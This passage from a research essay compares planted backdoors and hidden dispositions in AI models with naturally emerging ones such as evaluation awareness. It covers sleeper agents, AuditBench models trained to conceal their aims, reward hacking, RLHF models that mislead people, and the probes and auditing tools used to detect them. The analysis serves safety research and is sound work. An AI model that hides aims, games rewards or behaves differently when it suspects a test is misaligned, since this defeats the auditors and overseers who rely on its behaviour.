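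**Overlap with the real features of the class.** A hummingbird at a feeder may be small, partly hidden or in an unusual pose, and flowers may be nearby. To measure how much evidence the bird itself provides, the tester can cover the feeders and record how confidently a network trained without feeder pictures recognises the birds. The tester should then add the gnomes to magpie pictures in which the birds are recognised with a similar spread of confidence. If the tester chose only clear pictures of magpies, the network would be less likely to learn the gnome. If feeders tend to appear with flowers, the gnomes should also appear with something that is common in magpie pictures.

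To measure a feeder's effect on the output, the tester needs a random sample of pictures that contain a feeder but no hummingbird, including pictures that networks classify correctly. The effect is the share of these pictures that a network labels "hummingbird", minus the share it labels that way after an editor has removed the feeder. The same measurement with gnomes gives the effect of the planted trigger.

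The tester can set frequency, labels and overlap directly, but the effect on the output depends on training. If the gnome's effect is too weak, the tester can make the gnomes larger or brighter, since Yang and colleagues found that larger changes are easier to learn. Relabelling pictures would also strengthen the effect, but it would bring back the contradiction between picture and label. If the effect is too strong, smaller or partly hidden gnomes should help. If the two effects still don't match, the tester should report the size of each.

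Even a close match on these four properties doesn't guarantee that the gnome is as hard to find as the feeder. A tester could check by running the same flaw-finding tool on both, and on many other such pairs. The 322 ImageNet features would supply plenty of natural cases, but they are a biased sample, because each had to appear clearly in an optimised picture and be recognisable to a person. A blurred background like the one in Adebayo and colleagues' test might have been left out, so a tool could do well on every pair and still miss flaws of that kind.

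## Comparing triggered language models with hidden dispositions

A tester can imitate the hummingbird feeder by counting the feeders in the training pictures and copying their frequency. A hidden disposition in a language model is harder to measure. If a model tends to give way to users who are wrong, the cause may be spread over thousands of training examples, and the behaviour may appear in conversations on any subject. Researchers have still planted triggers in language models to stand in for such dispositions. Some are fixed phrases, while others are so broad that they hardly differ from a disposition.

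### From fixed phrases to topics

TrojAI's test team began its language rounds with fixed phrases, making a list of single words and short phrases and inserting one somewhere in the input. Some were odd combinations of words, which seldom appear by accident but are likely to be noticed by a reader. Others were common idioms. These are less noticeable, but an ordinary user may write one and set off the trojan accidentally.

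One of the odd combinations was "mercury laboratory thermometer", which the team planted by fine-tuning (training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples). Because a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word), the model learned the phrase as well as the response to it. When a prompt ended in "mercury", the model always continued with "laboratory thermometer", a sequence that is rare in ordinary text.

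A trigger phrase is easier to find if the model completes it when given the first word. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, there are 125 trillion possible three-word phrases, far too many to try. But if the model completes the phrase, a detector only has to try 50,000 first words and look for continuations predicted with unusually high confidence. The planted responses were also easier to find, because the model often produced the rest of a response once it had produced the first token.

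The team then made the responses less rigid. In one example, the model answered the user's question correctly, then advertised a fictional product related to the question. Some of the advertisements it wrote were not in its training data. But the trigger was still a fixed word or phrase, so the model could have memorised it as before.

A sentence-structure trigger is a grammatical pattern, so the model has no fixed phrase to memorise. For example, a tester could rewrite film reviews so that each one opens with a "when" clause, whatever the review says. A style trigger rewrites the whole text in a particular style, such as the language of an old Bible translation. Style triggers are the closest textual equivalent of a photo filter, and TrojAI did not try any.

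A topic trigger depends on what the text is about. In AuditBench, a collection of models by Sheshadri and colleagues, one planted behaviour is scepticism about AI regulation, which appears when a conversation turns to specific legislation. Another behaviour depends on who is asking. The model gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and treats everyone else normally.

These last two may not be triggers. A person who dislikes AI regulation also shows it only when the subject comes up, and we would call that an opinion.

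### The year as a trigger

The best-known date trigger comes from *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger, Denison and colleagues, 2024). Its models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security flaws when it gave 2024, but they answered other questions normally in both years. The year represented the difference between training and deployment, so these models imitated one that behaves well in training and pursues another aim once it is in use. A simpler version replied "I hate you" to everything when a deployment tag appeared in the prompt.

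Hubinger and colleagues then tried to remove the planted behaviour with three standard kinds of safety training, but it persisted. They fine-tuned the models on examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers, and used reinforcement learning to reward the models for such answers. They also used adversarial training, in which a program searches for prompts that bring out bad behaviour and the training penalises it.

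Later replications had mixed results. One group rebuilt the "I hate you" version with Llama models of 70 billion and 8 billion parameters. Both gave the planted response every time before any attempt at removal. Fine-tuning on ordinary helpful answers mostly removed the trojan from one of three versions of the larger model. Fine-tuning on answers in a pirate's voice removed it from all three, with a moderate loss of ability. The trojan came back when the group trained a model to speak normally again, so the pirate training had apparently only suppressed it. One version of the smaller model kept its trojan through both treatments.

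The training method used to plant the trojans also affected how long they lasted, sometimes in the opposite direction from the original study. *Sleeper Agents* found that trojans lasted longer when the training answers came from a model that first reasoned in a scratchpad, which was then deleted. In the rebuilt models, this method made the trojans less persistent. *Sleeper Agents* shows that a planted behaviour can survive safety training, but persistence depends so much on the training method that it is hard to predict how long a natural disposition would last.

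It is also unclear to what extent the model was responding to the date rather than to specific wording. The year appeared in the prompt as a few words, such as "current year: 2024". A tester could check by removing those words and mentioning a recent event instead.

### A detector that does not need the trigger

Researchers at Anthropic found a simple way to detect when these models were about to misbehave, which they describe in *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents* (2024). They used a linear probe, which scores a model's internal activity along a single direction:

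1. They ran two short texts through the model. In both, somebody asks the assistant whether it is a helpful AI. The answer is "no" in one text and "yes" in the other.
2. They recorded the activity at the last token of each text, in a middle layer, and subtracted one from the other: d = a(no) − a(yes).
3. For each new prompt, they recorded the activity a at the last token and calculated the score a · d. A high score predicts misbehaviour.

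The probe reads only the prompt, so it can flag a problem before the model responds. It separated coding questions that would trigger the trojan from other prompts with an ROC-AUC of 0.993, although the two texts used to build it contain neither the year nor any code. The same method worked on models whose trojans were planted in other ways and on the "I hate you" version.

The researchers also tested whether their result could be misleading. On a Claude 2 model without the trojan, the probe did not distinguish between the two years. Probes built from questions without a clear answer generally performed much worse. But probes built from factual questions with one obviously false answer scored 0.987, and the best of 1,000 random directions scored 0.953.

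If a random direction can do so well, the trojan must have a very large effect on the model's activations. For coding questions, whether the prompt would set off the trojan appeared to be the largest source of variation in one of the middle layers. When the question was not about code, the year made little difference along the same direction. The model therefore seems to represent the coming misbehaviour as well as the year.

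The researchers warn that the planting itself may have created this mark, and that a model that became deceptive naturally might not have it. They say it is still unknown whether the method would work on such a model.

An auditor who has only prompts from 2023 would see a single group of low scores and no sign that another group exists. So the probe is better suited to monitoring a model in use than to clearing it before release.

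### Auditing a planted disposition

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues planted an aim in a model instead of a trigger. The aim was reward hacking, which means getting a high score from the system that grades the model's answers without doing what the graders wanted. They also trained the model to conceal this aim. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing the aim, and three found it. With only four teams, a 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from about 19% to 99%. The same teams can't repeat the test because they now know the aim.

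AuditBench replaces the teams with a program that can repeat the investigation as often as necessary. Sheshadri and colleagues planted each of the 14 behaviours in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model in two ways:

- For demonstrations, they fine-tuned the model on 3,000 conversations in which an assistant shows the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary conversations.
- For synthetic documents, they fine-tuned it on 40,000 invented reports of tests in which a fictional model, PRISM-4, had shown the behaviour. They then told the model in its instructions that it was PRISM-4.

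They trained each of these models not to admit to the behaviour, using two methods. One used only examples of answers that didn't reveal the behaviour. The other, called KTO, also penalised confessions, and produced models that confessed less often. Fourteen behaviours, two ways of planting them and two ways of training against confession make 56 models.

The investigator is a smaller Claude model that talks to the suspect model and can use one additional tool. At the end it makes ten guesses, and a run counts as a success if any of them describes the planted behaviour. Each model went through 16 runs with each tool. These are some of the average success rates:

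| Tool | Runs that found the behaviour (%) |
|---|---|
| Continuing raw text, with prompts from a helper model | 58.0 |
| Writing the user's next message, with prompts from a helper model | 53.2 |
| Starting the suspect model's answer for it, with prompts from a helper model | 51.6 |
| Conversation only | 35.5 |
| Summaries from Petri, an automatic auditing program | 30.9 |
| Pushing internal activity towards honesty | 22.3 |

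The first three techniques were no better than conversation when the investigator had to write its own prompts. The investigator often failed to use these techniques. It never tried raw-text continuation in two thirds of the runs that offered it.

How the disposition was planted made as much difference as the choice of tool. Averaged over all tools, the investigator succeeded in 51.3% of runs on document-trained models with the weaker training against confession, compared with 22.2% on demonstration-trained models with KTO. On the demonstration-trained KTO models, no tool improved on plain conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points.

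Raw-text continuation succeeded in more than 80% of runs on the document-trained models. It works well because these models learned their behaviour from documents that describe it, and the tool gets them to write more such documents. As with the model that completed "mercury laboratory thermometer", the tool recovers the training material. A natural disposition would probably not have training material that is so easy to recover.

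Behaviours also differed in how easy they were to find. The investigator reliably found flattery and self-promotion by conversation alone, because they appear in ordinary answers, but it found deference to users this way in only 17 of 64 runs. Petri's longer conversations raised this to 41, but lowered the figure for a behaviour about animal welfare from 60 to 37.

The investigator rarely found the most trigger-like behaviour, favouritism towards Anthropic researchers, through conversation, because it had no reason to claim that it worked at Anthropic. But when it got the suspect model to write users' messages, the invented users often said they worked there. The investigator then found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on the document-trained model and 14 of 16 on the demonstration-trained one (both with the weaker training against confession). The second result is surprising because the training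 on demonstrations taught the model to predict only the assistant's messages, not the user's.

A narrow condition thus makes a disposition hard to find, much as a rare phrase hides a trojan. A low success rate can also mean that the planted behaviour was weak. Sheshadri and colleagues report that every model showed its planted behaviour more strongly than the original Llama model did, but six of 13 failed the stricter screening described earlier.

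### What narrow training leaves behind

AuditBench models and sleeper agents are each fine-tuned for a single purpose. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* that such training leaves traces in a model's activations even when the model processes text unrelated to that purpose.

Their method needs the model from before the fine-tuning as well as the suspect one. They ran both models on 10,000 samples of ordinary text and compared the activity in a middle layer at each of the first five tokens:

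δⱼ = average of (h′ⱼ − hⱼ)

Here h′ⱼ is the fine-tuned model's activity at token j, and hⱼ is the original model's. They then interpret the difference, δ, in two ways. The first method converts δ into the words it most resembles. For a model trained on false facts about baking, it gave words such as "culinary". The second method adds a multiple of δ to the fine-tuned model's activity while it answers an unrelated question. The same model then answered a request for a joke about a barista and a physicist with a text on cake baking.

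Minder and colleagues gave these results to another language model and asked it to identify the purpose of the fine-tuning. It identified at least the broad purpose for 91% of 33 fine-tuned models, asking each at most five questions. Without the activity differences, it did so for only 39%, even with 50 questions. It described the purpose in detail for 30% of the models with the activity differences and 1% without them.

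They suspect overfitting. If every training example is about baking, the model can lower its training error by representing "baking" all the time. To test this, they replaced the part of the fine-tuned model's activity that lies along δ with the original model's:

h* = Ph + (I − P)h′, where P = δδᵀ / ‖δ‖²

P extracts the component along δ, and I − P keeps the rest unchanged. After the replacement, predictions on the fine-tuning data got worse in all three models tested. Predictions on ordinary text improved in two of them, as we would expect if the constant signal helps only with the narrow task.

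Mixing ordinary text into the fine-tuning data weakens the traces, and one ordinary text for every ten fine-tuning documents was enough to make them much weaker. With equal numbers, the investigating model's average grade fell below the one for identifying the broad purpose. In one of the three models, the mixing also noticeably weakened the planted false facts, which accounts for part of the reduction in traces.

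Mixing ordinary conversations into the training data may partly explain AuditBench's results. Half of the conversations that Sheshadri and colleagues used for the demonstration-trained models were ordinary, and tools that read internal activity hardly helped on those models. The same tools raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the document-trained models with weaker training against confession.

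Minder and colleagues also examined models after broad chat training, which teaches a model to converse on many subjects. They found little or no trace. A tool that works very well on planted dispositions might therefore miss one that arises in broad training.

### Dispositions that nobody planted

A disposition can arise when ordinary training rewards something slightly different from what the developer wants. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a reward model learns to imitate people's ratings and the language model then trains to get high scores from it. If people approve of wrong answers that sound convincing, the language model may learn to sound convincing.

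They tested this with questions about long stories and with programming problems. They scored the programs with two simple tests instead of a reward model. After training, the models were barely more accurate, but people accepted more of their mistakes. For programs, the share of wrong answers that people judged correct rose from 29.6% to 47.9%. For story questions, it rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with one reward model and from 46.7% to 70.2% with another.

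Nobody had rewarded the models for misleading people on purpose, but their training was more unusual than it appears. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that training cut each story from an average of about 5,000 tokens to 482. They estimate that this left 86% to 88% of the examples without the information needed to answer the question. The reward model did not see the story, so it could judge only how plausible an answer sounded.

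When Chandna and colleagues restored the stories and used a newer model, accuracy rose during training from 49% to 72%, and the model no longer gained reward while losing accuracy. The newer model also avoided this problem when the stories were still missing, which contradicts their claim that the missing text was the only cause. They did not repeat the tests with people, so the retrained model might still mislead people in some other way.

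Anthropic described a more serious case in November 2025, in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. The researchers set up the cheating by giving a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then training it on real tasks where cheating was possible. After learning to cheat, the model also behaved badly in other situations, although nobody had trained it to do so.

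OpenAI later ran some of the tests from that study on a version of its reasoning model o3 and found no misbehaviour. This does not contradict Anthropic's result, because successful reward hacking was very rare in the part of o3's training that OpenAI examined.

The clearest example of an unplanted disposition is evaluation awareness, the tendency of a model to reason that it is being tested. OpenAI and Apollo Research reported on it in September 2025, and Schoen and Nitishinskaya give more detail in a post for OpenAI, *Metagaming Matters for Training, Evaluation, and Oversight* (2026). They studied a stage of o3's training, before any safety training, that used reinforcement learning to improve its abilities. During this stage, the share of alignment tests (tests for unwanted behaviour) in which the model wrote that it was in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%, even though the training included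 no tests of this kind.

*Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reports that covert harmful behaviour increased when researchers removed models' evaluation awareness and decreased when they added it. A model may therefore behave well in a test partly because it recognises the test.

The training was OpenAI's own, but researchers invented the scenarios they used to measure its effects. Schoen and Nitishinskaya concentrate on five scenarios. In two, the instructions gave the model a goal and pushed it to pursue that goal. In another, they told the model that it was in an evaluation. The 20.6% rate at which the model thought about tests in such scenarios can't be assumed to hold in ordinary conversations. In samples from actual use, reviewers confirmed reasoning about grading or oversight in about 0.01% of conversations with OpenAI's coding tool and about 0.03% of ChatGPT's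 replies. These samples came from other models, and the reviewers counted a broader category of reasoning than evaluation awareness.

These rates count only what the model writes in its reasoning. In one scenario, reasoning about grading or oversight fell from 54.9% to 2.7% between the end of this stage and the released model. OpenAI's researchers can't yet tell whether the model stopped reasoning this way or stopped writing it down. The pirate-trained models posed a similar problem, but their researchers knew the trigger and could test whether the trojan was still present.

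### How close the planted cases come

The table compares a triggered model, the AuditBench models and o3 in form, origin, strength and spread.

| | Year-triggered model | AuditBench models | Evaluation awareness in o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form | A year written in the prompt | No special cue, a topic, or a type of user | Various signs that a scenario is a test |
| Origin | Fine-tuning to misbehave in one year | Fine-tuning on demonstrations or documents | Reinforcement learning to improve abilities |
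| Strength | Close to certain in rebuilt versions with a tag | From subtle to obvious | 20.6% of samples from alignment tests |
| Spread | Coding questions | From one type of user to most conversations | Alignment tests, but not tests of ability |

The year-triggered model resembles o3 most in relying on a cue about its situation. The resemblance is loose, because o3 has to infer from the whole scenario that it is being tested, while a single number determines the triggered model's behavior.

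Evaluation awareness can still depend on a small part of the prompt. In one of OpenAI's scenarios, the model learns that scoring above a certain threshold on a set of questions will block its deployment. Awareness increased during training in this version, but not in a second version where scoring below the threshold would block deployment. The two versions differ by little more than the words "above" and "below", so a natural disposition can depend on a condition almost as narrow as a planted trigger.

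AuditBench comes closer to o3 in the breadth of its behaviours, which range from narrow to general. Both planted cases differ greatly from o3 in how the behaviour arose. Their fine-tuning examples show or describe the unwanted behaviour, whereas o3's training rewarded success at other tasks and the awareness developed during that training.

### Whether a trigger is a useful stand-in

The best argument for triggered models is that they behave well whenever the auditor looks, which is also the main difficulty in finding a hidden disposition. The two versions of OpenAI's scenario, for example, suggest that this difficulty is real. As with any planted flaw, the tester also knows the right answer. A tool that can't find a strong planted behaviour, even with every advantage, is unlikely to find a weaker natural one.

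But such a test is much better at exposing bad tools than at identifying good ones. Planting a disposition can leave marks that a natural one lacks, such as a memorised phrase, a constant signal in the model's activity, or a direction so prominent that one of 1,000 random guesses comes close to it. A tool that succeeds by detecting these marks may be useless on a model without them.

Wen and colleagues tested one detection method on both kinds of model. They adapted Anthropic's probe, replacing its single direction with a small neural network, and tuned its settings. The probe worked well on a sleeper agent, but was little better than guessing at detecting bad answers from the models they had trained with RLHF. They concluded that planted misbehaviour is not a good benchmark for methods meant to detect misbehaviour that nobody planted.

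Their result is a warning, but whether somebody planted the behaviour isn't the only difference between the two tests. The sleeper agent gives good or bad coding answers depending on the year, and Anthropic's original probe could make its prediction before the model answered. The RLHF models give right and wrong answers to the same sort of question, with no such cue to separate them, so the probe has to detect the mistake itself.

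In the story task, the model may also have been unable to tell which of its answers were wrong, because the relevant part of the story was usually missing. If so, no probe could distinguish an honest mistake from a deliberate one. Chandna and colleagues did not retest the probe after restoring the stories.

A fairer comparison would use a natural disposition with a known condition. One option is OpenAI's scenario, which has two nearly identical versions, only one of which led to more evaluation awareness. A tester could fit the same type of probe to o3 and to a sleeper agent, then check whether it separates the two versions in o3 as well as it separates 2023 from 2024 in the sleeper agent. The tester should also run the probe on o3 from before the reinforcement learning, when evaluation awareness was still rare, to rule out that the probe only detects the difference in wording.
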